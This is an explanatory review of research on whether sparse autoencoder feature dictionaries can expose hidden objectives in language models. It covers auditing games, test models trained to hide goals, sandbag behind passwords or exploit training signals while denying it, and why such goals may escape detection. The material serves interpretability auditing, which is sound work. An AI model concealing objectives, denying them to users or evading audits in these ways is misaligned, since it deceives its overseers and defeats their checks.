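# Whether feature dictionaries trained on ordinary text contain features for a model's hidden or rarely expressed objectives

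## What a feature dictionary is, and what it must do to reveal a hidden objective

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model in order to break the model's internal activity into parts that people can read. Each part, or feature, ideally stands for one concept, such as a particular bridge, a bug in computer code or a flattering tone. The full set of features that one autoencoder learns for one layer of one model is its dictionary. (Many researchers call the features "latents".)

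Some researchers use dictionaries for auditing, which here means looking for goals or habits that a model has but does not disclose. They hope that a goal that never comes up in conversation is still represented inside the model, and that the dictionary has a feature for it. But dictionaries are usually trained on ordinary web text or chat logs that nobody selected for showing the behaviour under investigation. A goal that is hidden, or that surfaces only in unusual situations, may hardly appear in such text.

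### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record the activation, but interpreting it is harder. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We learn little about what the model is processing from knowing that this neuron is active.

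*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses that would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. The first is that models represent concepts as directions in the space of possible activations. The second is that models represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. If both are true, an activation is roughly a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover that set.

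Let x be the activation of one token. The encoder turns x into a longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here W_e and W_d are matrices of learned weights, b_e and b_d are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each position in z belongs to one feature. The number at that position is the feature's strength on the token, and the matching column of W_d is the feature's direction. A feature fires when its strength is above zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over the tokens of the training text:

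‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths, which penalizes every feature that fires, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss in this form and holds every column of W_d at length one. Without a limit on column length, the network could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z on each token.

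Training favors features that lower the average error on the training text, whether or not they are meaningful or relevant to an auditor. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could include information about a hidden objective.

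### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. A dictionary has far too many of them for people to inspect, so a language model usually writes the labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic method in *Position*. The labelling model is shown some texts on which the feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and is asked what the strong ones have in common. Wang and colleagues score the label by having the labelling model predict which held-out texts will activate the feature and counting how often it is right.

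A good score means the label predicts when the feature fires on the kind of text used in the test. It is weaker evidence about weak activations, or about a model that has since changed. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with examples from the 20 texts that activate each one most strongly, and they report that weaker activations of their "Golden Gate Bridge" feature also cover other bridges and monuments. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name fits less than a tenth of that feature's activations, an estimate made by eye from the published graph. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, treat every automatic label as a hypothesis and check it against new examples and interventions, which seems the right approach for auditing.

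### Which text, and which model

The phrase "trained on ordinary data" conflates the choice of text with the choice of which model's activations to record as it processes that text. The model under audit is often a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, meaning that developers trained it further on a narrower set of examples. A dictionary can be trained on activations from either version.

| | Activations of the original model | Activations of the altered model |
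|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Neither the text nor the model contains the goal | The model has the goal, but the text may never activate it |
| Text that shows the behaviour | The model processes examples of the behaviour but has no such goal | The goal is present and the text can activate it |

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published a study of each comparison, and in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* they warn readers not to confuse the two. In the earlier study, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, they moved dictionaries between an original ("base") model and its chat version. This worked well for two model families and failed for a third. In the later study they held the model fixed and changed the text, and the text mattered more for the concept they were looking for.

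*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of changing the text and the model, using six models. The dictionaries were trained on web text and the original models. Switching the input to chat text raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2 to 3%. These results are reassuring for general use, but they are much less informative about auditing, because an objective that affects one reply in ten thousand could be missing from the reconstruction without noticeably changing the average.

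Public chat logs pose another problem because their replies usually come from other models. When researchers run a log through the altered model, it processes answers it did not generate. A goal that affects what the model generates may stay inactive during this processing. Kissane and colleagues suggest that replies generated by the model itself might give a better dictionary, but they did not test this.

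### Hidden objectives and the models that imitate them

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not admit to when users ask. Real cases make poor tests because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model on purpose (an implanted behaviour) and check whether a method can find it. The resulting model is a test model, usually called a "model organism" in the field. An implanted behaviour need not be a goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implant habits such as flattery as well as more goal-like dispositions such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then train the models not to confess.

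In an auditing game, investigators try to find out what a test model contains. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuild the test model from one such game, in which four human teams investigated a model that exploited flaws in its training signal and concealed doing so. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless decoy models to their game, so investigators could also lose by wrongly flagging a decoy. This is closer to real auditing, where most suspicions will probably be false.

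Hidden objectives differ in when they operate. Some are active in every reply. If a model flatters every user and denies it, for example, any ordinary conversation contains the evidence, and the auditor has to pick it out. Others are inactive until a trigger appears. A trigger is an input condition that switches the behaviour on or off, such as an exact password or a broad topic. Until it appears, the altered model can behave just like a harmless one, and its activations on ordinary prompts may contain no sign of the objective. Taylor and colleagues use the reverse arrangement, in which the model performs badly by default and a password restores its ability.

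Many cases fall in between. A model with a political loyalty can act on it without being given a password, but a request for a pasta recipe gives it no opportunity to do so.

### Five conditions

Suppose someone has trained a chat model to favour one company's products, but only when it writes purchasing advice. The model denies any preference when users ask. A dictionary can expose this objective only if five conditions hold.

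1. The model represents the objective. At the layer under study, some direction or small group of directions must stand for favouring the company. Training may instead have left a scatter of small habits, such as a slightly higher probability for the company's name after "I would go with". The relevant computation may also happen at a different layer. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, studied only the middle of the model.

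2. A feature covers it. The dictionary might have entries for shopping, for price comparisons and for the company's name, yet none for the bias. In that case the reconstruction either breaks the direction up among many loosely related features or leaves it in the error.

3. The feature fires on the inputs examined. If the auditor tries poems, code and history questions, a perfectly good feature for the bias stays at zero. Purchasing prompts may not be enough either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines features that track whether a question is answerable, and finds that they carry over inconsistently from one domain to another. A feature that fires on advice about laptops might miss advice about hospital beds.

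4. Its label is informative. The labelling model saw ordinary text, and there the feature may have fired mostly on advertisements. The label then reads "promotional language". Worse mismatches occur in practice: in the replicated test model, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that fires when the model exploits its training signal, but whose usual territory is technical and scientific text, including chemistry.

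5. The auditor recognises what it means. "Promotional language" may appear in a list with hundreds of other entries, and it does not look strange in a reply about what to buy. The auditor has to wonder why it is there and then check who benefits. The AuditBench experiments used an AI agent as the auditor, and Sheshadri and colleagues give three main reasons why useful evidence did not help it: the agent made too little use of the tool, could not tell signal from noise, or failed to turn what it saw into a hypothesis.

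A failure at any of these points leaves the auditor with a list of unremarkable features, similar to what a harmless model would produce. The auditor can't tell from the audit whether the dictionary lacks the feature, the prompts didn't activate it, or the auditor overlooked it, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

Researchers who built the test model can do better, because they know what to look for. They can compare the model's activations on purchasing advice before and after the objective was implanted, which tests the first condition, and then search the dictionary for features close to the direction that changed. They can also run the right prompts, read the texts behind a label, and give the same evidence to people who don't know the hidden objective. Only this last step tests whether an audit would have worked. Taylor and colleagues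 say of their own study that a method's looking promising once everyone knew the answer is not strong evidence that the investigators could have won with it.

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts nobody specified, and that they do poorly when the user already has a concept in mind, since simpler methods detect or control it better. A hidden objective seems to be an unspecified concept, but in the successes they describe, the researchers knew what they wanted to explain. In one, they had news headlines with engagement figures and picked out the features that predicted engagement. In another, they watched a model complete a particular task, such as an addition. The auditor of the purchasing model has no such starting point unless somebody has already noticed odd recommendations. In that case, the relevant feature is much easier to find, but much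 of the audit is already done.

### Why a rare goal might be missing, and why it might not

On one view, a dictionary trained on ordinary text has no feature for a rare goal because the goal never appears in that text. The training loss is an average over the text, and a feature for something that never occurs there cannot lower it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) notes that ordinary training favours frequent concepts, and proposes specialised dictionaries for rare ones. The argument is stronger when the activations come from the original model, which did not have the goal.

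Wu and Che report a result that fits this view. They trained a shared dictionary on web text using four models, attached a fifth model to it, and then trained a second dictionary on what the first failed to reconstruct. The fifth model had an implanted objective, in one case promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six runs, the implanted objective was the top-ranked feature of the second dictionary. For one of the two models they audited, they also trained a conventional dictionary, which did not rank the objective first. The result is encouraging for auditing but does not show why the first dictionary missed the objective. That dictionary was not trained on the audited model, and it left 59% of the variance unexplained for one model and 73% for the other, so the remainder must have contained much besides rare goals.

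The opposite expectation is that a goal is made of common concepts, which the dictionary already has. Favouring a company in purchasing advice involves recommending, praising, comparing products and naming a firm, all of which are common in web text. Galichin and colleagues argue more generally that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones. To test this, they looked at tokens on which the original model and its chat version had clearly diverged. The old dictionary still captured much of what was specific to the chat version, even though the two versions shared only 10 to 50% of the features active in either. Further support comes from Templeton and colleagues, who found that features from a dictionary trained only on text also fired on images of the same things, so features can respond to data very different from what the dictionary was trained on.

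Neither finding concerns a hidden goal. Turning a base model into a chat model affects nearly every reply, so the findings may not hold for a narrow bias. Galichin and colleagues cite other research that found new features after fine-tuning. Finding a feature for a relevant concept also doesn't show that the model acts on it. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

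The two expectations predict different results. If the feature is missing, adding text that shows the behaviour, or retraining the dictionary on the altered model, should produce a clear one. If goals reuse common concepts, the ordinary dictionary should already contain features that fire differently once the model acquires the goal, though their labels would describe only their everyday use. In that case, the auditor of the purchasing model would find a "promotional language" feature firing in the right place, but would still have to notice that the model praises only one company.

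## How often a concept must appear before a dictionary learns it

The training loss is an average over the text, so a simplified calculation can show roughly how often a concept must appear for a dictionary to learn it, and what a rare concept competes with.

### The value of one more feature

Suppose a concept has its own unit direction d, perpendicular to the directions of all other concepts. The activation contains d with strength a on a fraction p of tokens, and doesn't contain it on the rest. If the dictionary has no feature for d, how much would adding one reduce the loss?

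Without the feature, each token with the concept adds a² to the squared error. With a feature that fires at strength z on these tokens, each of them adds

(a − z)² + λz

where the second term is the sparsity penalty. The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. (If a is below λ/2, the best strength is zero and the feature is useless.) At the best strength the token adds

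(λ/2)² + λ(a − λ/2) = λa − λ²/4

so the saving on that token is

a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)²

Only a fraction p of tokens contain the concept, so the average loss falls by p(a − λ/2)².

The post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* works through nearly the same case and points out that p has no effect on the best strength. In this simple setting, frequency determines only whether the feature is worth having. The post's measurements of dictionaries for a small model matched the prediction about strength but not the one about frequency. Frequent features had shrunk more, so the one-concept case is only a guide.

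If a = 5 and λ = 2, a token with the concept adds 25 to the loss when the dictionary lacks the feature and 9 when it has it, so the feature reduces the loss by 16 each time it fires. If the concept appears on 1 token in 100 million, the feature reduces the average loss per token by 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The concept would appear about four times in a training text of 400 million tokens.

This gain is tiny but positive, so a dictionary with unlimited room could include the feature. Real dictionaries have a fixed number of features, and a rare concept competes for them with refinements of common ones. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for contracts that fires on 1 token in 1,000, and that splitting it into separate features for leases and employment contracts would save 0.5 per firing. The split would save 5 × 10⁻⁴ per token, about 3,000 times as much as the rare concept's feature. To match that at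 the same strength, the rare concept would have to appear on about 1 token in 32,000.

Templeton and colleagues observed such splitting for San Francisco, which had one feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how a dictionary allocates its features among concepts. They write the expected loss as Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is the frequency of concept i and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it when the dictionary has assigned it nᵢ features. If each concept needs exactly one feature, the best dictionary of N features covers only the N most common concepts. Concepts that vary continuously can take up many more features. When the directions for a concept form a circle, for instance, a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by dividing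 the circle into ever shorter arcs. In a simulation where the most common concept behaved this way, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries lose features like this. The effect disappeared in their tests when the points also varied in distance from the centre.

Dictionaries also learn rare concepts more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) considers frequencies that fall with rank i as i^(−α). Under plain gradient descent, the slowest of K directions then takes at least K^α times as long as the fastest to achieve the same proportional reduction in error. With 10,000 concepts and α = 1, that is a factor of 10,000. Most researchers use optimisers that rescale the training steps, so the real factor may be smaller. The paper proposes a training rule that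 divides out the frequency, and reports better learning of rare features on synthetic data.

Such rules do not help when p is zero. This is the case when the dictionary is trained on the original model and only the altered model has the goal. Any feature in that dictionary that points along d does so because of its random starting weights.

For the altered model, p depends on when the goal is active, which we can't determine by counting words in the text. Suppose the model that favours one company represents this goal whenever it processes purchasing advice, and that 1 token in 10,000 of a chat log belongs to such advice. A feature for the goal would then be worth 1.6 × 10⁻³ per token, three times as much as splitting the contracts feature. A feature for a goal that only a password activates would be worth nothing on the same log. Refitting the dictionary to the altered model can therefore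 help it learn a feature for the purchasing goal, but not for the password-activated one.

### What becomes of a direction without a feature

An activation that contains an uncovered direction still passes through the dictionary. Let v, of length one, be the direction for favouring the company, and suppose the dictionary has no feature for it. It does have a feature for promotional language with direction d₁ and another for company names with direction d₂, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Let

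v = 0.6d₁ + 0.3d₂ + r

where the remainder r is perpendicular to both. The squared lengths add up to one, so ‖r‖² = 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.55. Even the best combination of the two features leaves 55% of the squared length of v unexplained.

The sparsity penalty makes this worse. If v appears with strength 5, its components along d₁ and d₂ are 3 and 1.5. With λ = 2, the features fire at 2 and 0.5, and the unexplained share rises to 63%. If v appears with strength 2, the component along d₂ is only 0.6, and the company-name feature doesn't fire.

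In the stronger case, an auditor sees "promotional language" at 2 and "company names" at 0.5. An ordinary advertisement with the same two components would produce the same readings. Only r distinguishes the covert bias from the advertisement, and r ends up in the reconstruction error, which a list of active features doesn't show.

Partial coverage also weakens the training pressure to learn a dedicated feature for v. The two existing features already reduce the loss on such a token from 25 to 20.75, so a dedicated feature would reduce it by another 11.75 each time it fired, instead of by 16.

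Templeton and colleagues point out that information about a concept can be present even when the dictionary has no feature for it, because a model can identify a specific concept by combining broader ones. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. This helps the auditor only if the existing features cover most of the concept's direction and the auditor thinks to read them together.

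### Frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence on rarity comes from Templeton and colleagues (May 2024). They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named a concept, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a language model label each one. A person then judged whether any label specifically described the concept. The model could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

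They repeated the test for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and estimated how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. Common names nearly always had a feature and the rarest ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million live ones and puts the threshold at very roughly 1 token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that accounts for 1 token in 100 million would need a dictionary with about eight times as many live features to have an even chance.

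The test for dead features is biased against rare concepts. A feature that correctly fires once in 100 million tokens would usually not fire in a sample of 10 million, so it would count as dead. Most dead features are probably failures of training, but an auditor who discards them all might discard some useful ones.

The threshold is harder to apply to hidden goals. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single word can name, and a goal has no such word to count. They also trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text much like the one used to train Claude, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's mattered. These frequencies differ greatly for an implanted objective, because researchers train the model on many examples of a behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary text. The refusal experiment by Kissane and colleagues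 is more informative on this point because it varied only the dictionary's text.

### Dictionaries for chosen subjects

*Decoding Dark Matter* builds each specialised dictionary from an existing general one. It uses a small "seed" set of examples of the subject to search a large general corpus for related passages, then continues training the dictionary on those passages alone.

In the physics experiment, 9,200 tokens of seed text were used to find 13.9 million tokens of web text for further training. The paper compares several ways of finding this text. Matching by meaning, using numerical representations of the passages, worked better than matching by keywords, especially when the test text had a different format from the seed. Re-ranking the matches by their estimated influence on the dictionary's training improved results slightly more. Continued training on the full web corpus gave the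 worst results. The specialised dictionary also had features for a larger proportion of the rare words in physics papers. A word counted as covered if it was among the ten that some feature most strongly promoted in the model's output.

A second experiment in the paper used a classifier that tells professors from nurses. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender. The researchers removed the features that carried gender information and tested the classifier on a balanced set. The lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession was 76.0% with the general dictionary and 88.5% with a specialised dictionary built from only five example biographies. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, nearly closing the gap.

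This is a good result for removing a known bias but weak evidence about discovering unknown ones, because gender is a common concept and the researchers used labelled data to choose which features to remove. The paper also acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of the seed, and an auditor who did not already suspect something would not have one.

The paper's other proposal needs less prior knowledge. It replaces the average loss with a "tilted" one,

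(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(tLᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples and t sets the tilt. As t grows, the expression approaches the largest single loss, so a badly reconstructed rare example can outweigh thousands of well reconstructed common ones. On a tiny model of children's stories, this reduced the errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. The dictionary in that test had only 64 features, which is a long way from an audit, but the idea suits auditing better than specialisation does because nobody has to name the subject. The rare example must still be somewhere in the text.

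Later work has mostly focused on choosing the subject matter of the training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than public general dictionaries of the same size for the same models, and they contained features for topics as narrow as infectious mononucleosis. A linear function of the activation also predicted less of their reconstruction error than it did for the general dictionaries, which suggests that fewer directions still lacked a feature.

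In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) keep the general dictionary and train a second one, with 1,024 features, on whatever the first fails to reconstruct in a chosen domain. Wu and Che's audit uses a similar arrangement. For one of the two models Koriagin and colleagues tested, the share of variance explained changed as follows.

| Text | General dictionary | With the second dictionary |
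|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| United Nations debates | 69% | 77% |

Results on general text changed by less than 1%. Retraining the whole dictionary on the debates raised the figure for debates to 85% but cut the figure for general text from 72% to about 52%.

Chemistry and Russian are broad subjects, so better reconstruction of them doesn't show that a dictionary would learn a feature for one strange habit. Auditors could perhaps still use the method to check a specific suspicion with little effort. An auditor who wonders about purchasing advice can collect relevant text, run it through the altered model and train a small extra dictionary on the existing dictionary's reconstruction errors. The auditor would have to repeat this for politics, medical advice, computer security and anything else worth checking.

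### Why absence from one dictionary proves little

Two dictionaries trained on the same model and text with the same settings can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other and measured how closely the two directions agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same counterpart, each with an agreement of at least 0.7.

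Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on the model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of 32,000 features trained on a smaller model shared 42%, and when Paulo and Belrose trained nine such dictionaries, about 35% of features appeared in only one. The features that fired most often tended to appear in all nine, and those that fired least often in only one. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

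Some features that appear in only one dictionary are useful. One run had a well-scoring feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its counterpart in another run responded to fragments inside longer words. An auditor interested in legal citations would have had a useful feature only with the first run's seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less instability. They trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries were much smaller than the one for Llama, and they compared only decoder directions, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Training a few more dictionaries is unlikely to find a particular feature that rarely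 recurs. If a feature has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, an auditor needs about 45 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

These unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about 1 in 560, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They mostly responded to things such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction. A single dictionary may therefore be missing little that matters on ordinary text. This is only mildly reassuring for an audit, because a hidden goal would also matter little on ordinary text. Many such goals would be active far less often than even these unstable features.

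Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs together occupied much the same region of activation space, but each run divided it differently. A feature missing from one dictionary may therefore correspond to a direction that the dictionary partly covers with several other features, as happened to v. More data may reduce the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries can function well with far less activation data than researchers normally use, but that different runs recover the same features more reliably as the amount of data grows.

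### Why a promising feature needs a control

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of treating a feature with a suspicious label as a discovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for caution.

The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, so that the dictionaries could be checked against the right answer. The most common direction appeared in about 1 in 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Rarity was only part of the problem. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered almost all of them, but the other three types still recovered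 almost none.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary dictionaries trained on real language models with versions whose training they had restricted. The most successful version kept every feature's direction close to its random starting point. It scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features can identify concepts such as sentiment or profession, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether changing features edits one fact without altering others.

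These results do not show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. Directions counted as "close" if their agreement with the starting direction was at least 0.8, which leaves up to 36% of the squared length free for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score dropped to around 0.6 and the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues describe the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict on the method. The results do undermine the inference that a feature with a good label is a real component of the model, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

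Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, deal with the same difficulty in image models. They match features to attributes that people have annotated, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They then subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder gets from the same procedure, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates and so scores higher by luck. They also check, using pairs of images that differ in one attribute, whether the matched features respond in the right direction. The auditor of the purchasing model could similarly repeat the search with an untrained dictionary, and then swap the favoured company for a competitor in otherwise identical prompts, since a feature that fires equally for both companies is probably about advertising.

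## The refusal direction: one model, two training texts

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for building a bomb. Earlier work, which Galichin and colleagues build on, had shown that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls refusal. Refusal isn't a hidden objective, since the model openly declines to help. But it allows the cleanest controlled test of how training text affects a safety-relevant feature, because researchers can find its direction without a dictionary and then measure how well a dictionary covers it.

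Kissane and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a chat model with about half a billion parameters. The layer is roughly halfway through the model. Each dictionary has 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations between users and various chatbots. Nobody selected the chat log for its refusals, so both texts count as ordinary data.

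The researchers also wrapped each Pile passage in Qwen's format for user instructions. Without this step, the web dictionary's training text would not have contained the markers that separate a request from a reply, where the refusal direction is measured.

### Computing and reconstructing the direction

The researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activation x at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts its reply. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

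r = mean of x over harmful prompts − mean of x over harmless prompts

To test a dictionary, they replaced every activation with the dictionary's reconstruction x̂ and took the same difference, which gives a reconstructed direction r̂. Since x̂ = W_d z + b_d, the offset b_d appears in both averages and cancels. What remains is

r̂ = Σ cⱼwⱼ

where wⱼ is the direction of feature j and cⱼ is its average strength on the harmful prompts minus its average strength on the harmless ones. A feature that fires equally on both kinds of prompt contributes nothing.

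Two measures compare r̂ with r. Cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The relative error, ‖r − r̂‖ / ‖r‖, also counts differences in length, so it is above 0 when r̂ points the same way as r but is too short.

Neither measure shows whether a person could interpret r̂, because it may be a sum over hundreds of features. The researchers therefore ranked the features by the size of cⱼ, kept the top k, and refitted their coefficients to match r as closely as possible. If a small k gives a good match, an auditor has only a few features to read.

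### Similar scores, different features

On the usual measures, each dictionary did somewhat better on the kind of text it had learned from.

| Text used for testing | Dictionary | Features firing per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Chat | Web | 75 | 75.4% |
| Web | Chat | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% |

Another common measure is how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 0% means predictions are as poor as if the activation had been wiped out, and 100% means no damage. On chat text, the chat dictionary scored 96.2% and the web dictionary 95.1%. Someone choosing a dictionary for an audit would have little reason to worry about a gap of about one point.

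The web dictionary needed more than 32 features to match the refusal direction r better than a single feature of the chat dictionary did. The chat dictionary's full reconstruction was also closer to r on both measures, even though it used fewer features per token. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticises the field's reliance on reconstruction error and prediction loss, and argues for testing dictionaries on useful tasks instead. The refusal experiment illustrates the problem, since few tokens come at the end of a harmful request and errors on them have little effect on average scores.

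The researchers then read the texts on which the three highest-ranked features of each dictionary fired most strongly.

| Dictionary | cⱼ | Where the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chat | 0.92 | The same place, often after requests for sexual content |
| Chat | −0.79 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmless request |
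| Web | 1.18 | Formatting tokens, often at the end of a chatbot's reply |
| Web | 0.99 | Line breaks and some formatting tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web | −0.84 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The researchers call these readings shallow, and they knew they were looking for refusal. Even so, an auditor could recognise the chat dictionary's first feature as related to refusal, while the web dictionary's chemistry feature would probably look like noise. The examples for all the features came from chat text, so even the web dictionary's features were interpreted from relevant examples. A label for the chemistry feature written from web text might have been even less informative.

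The web dictionary's feature best aligned with r was related to harm, and fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred in a prompt. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harmful things but seldom contains harmful requests, so a feature for such requests would not have been useful enough for the dictionary to learn. In a steering test, which checks whether intervening on a feature changes the model's behavior, the chat dictionary's best-aligned feature influenced refusals more than the web dictionary's did.

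More web text would probably not have closed the gap. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of similar size on a larger model and found that explained variance levelled off at 40 to 80 million different activations, far fewer than the 400 million tokens used for the web dictionary. Explained variance is an average, so a rare feature could still appear later without affecting it. But Kissane and colleagues also trained a dictionary on only the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, and it reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web dictionary, which was trained on four times as much text.

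### Text against model

Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on activations from the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using the same two texts. They then tested all four dictionaries against the chat model's refusal direction. Each dictionary explained 79 to 81% of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on.

Using chat text helped a dictionary capture the refusal direction more than using the chat model did. The dictionary trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and it contained a single feature that was better aligned with the direction.

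A likely explanation for this result is that the base model already represents whether a request is harmful, and chat training connects this representation to a refusal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) supports the first half of this explanation. It tests probes, simple classifiers that read one direction in the activations. Probes for harmful requests, trained on base models from four families, kept roughly the same accuracy on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each base model, although the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Two directions 35 degrees apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so a feature learned from the base model could remain a fair match.

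A hidden objective may have no such precursor in the base model. For example, the base version of the purchasing model has no preference for the company. The refusal result therefore gives auditors a reason to choose the training text carefully, but it is only weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter.

The choice of Qwen may also have influenced the outcome. Galichin and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on base models worked almost as well on chat models in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in the other two families they tested. They attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen2.5 base models' training data. If the same is true of the older Qwen 1.5, its base and chat versions were unusually similar, and the comparison understates how much the model matters.

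### Why good transfer on average is compatible with poor coverage

In the earlier transfer study by Kissane and colleagues, the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B predicted web text almost as well with base-model dictionaries as with dictionaries made for the chat versions. The exception was the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat training.

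Even in the successful cases, the transferred dictionaries could not reconstruct a small number of extremely large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, and the researchers excluded these from most of their tests. Many came from the marker at the start of a text, and in Mistral's chat version nearly half came from line breaks. Training the Mistral dictionary on another 5 million tokens of the chat version's activations fixed the problem, far fewer than the 800 million tokens needed to train one from scratch.

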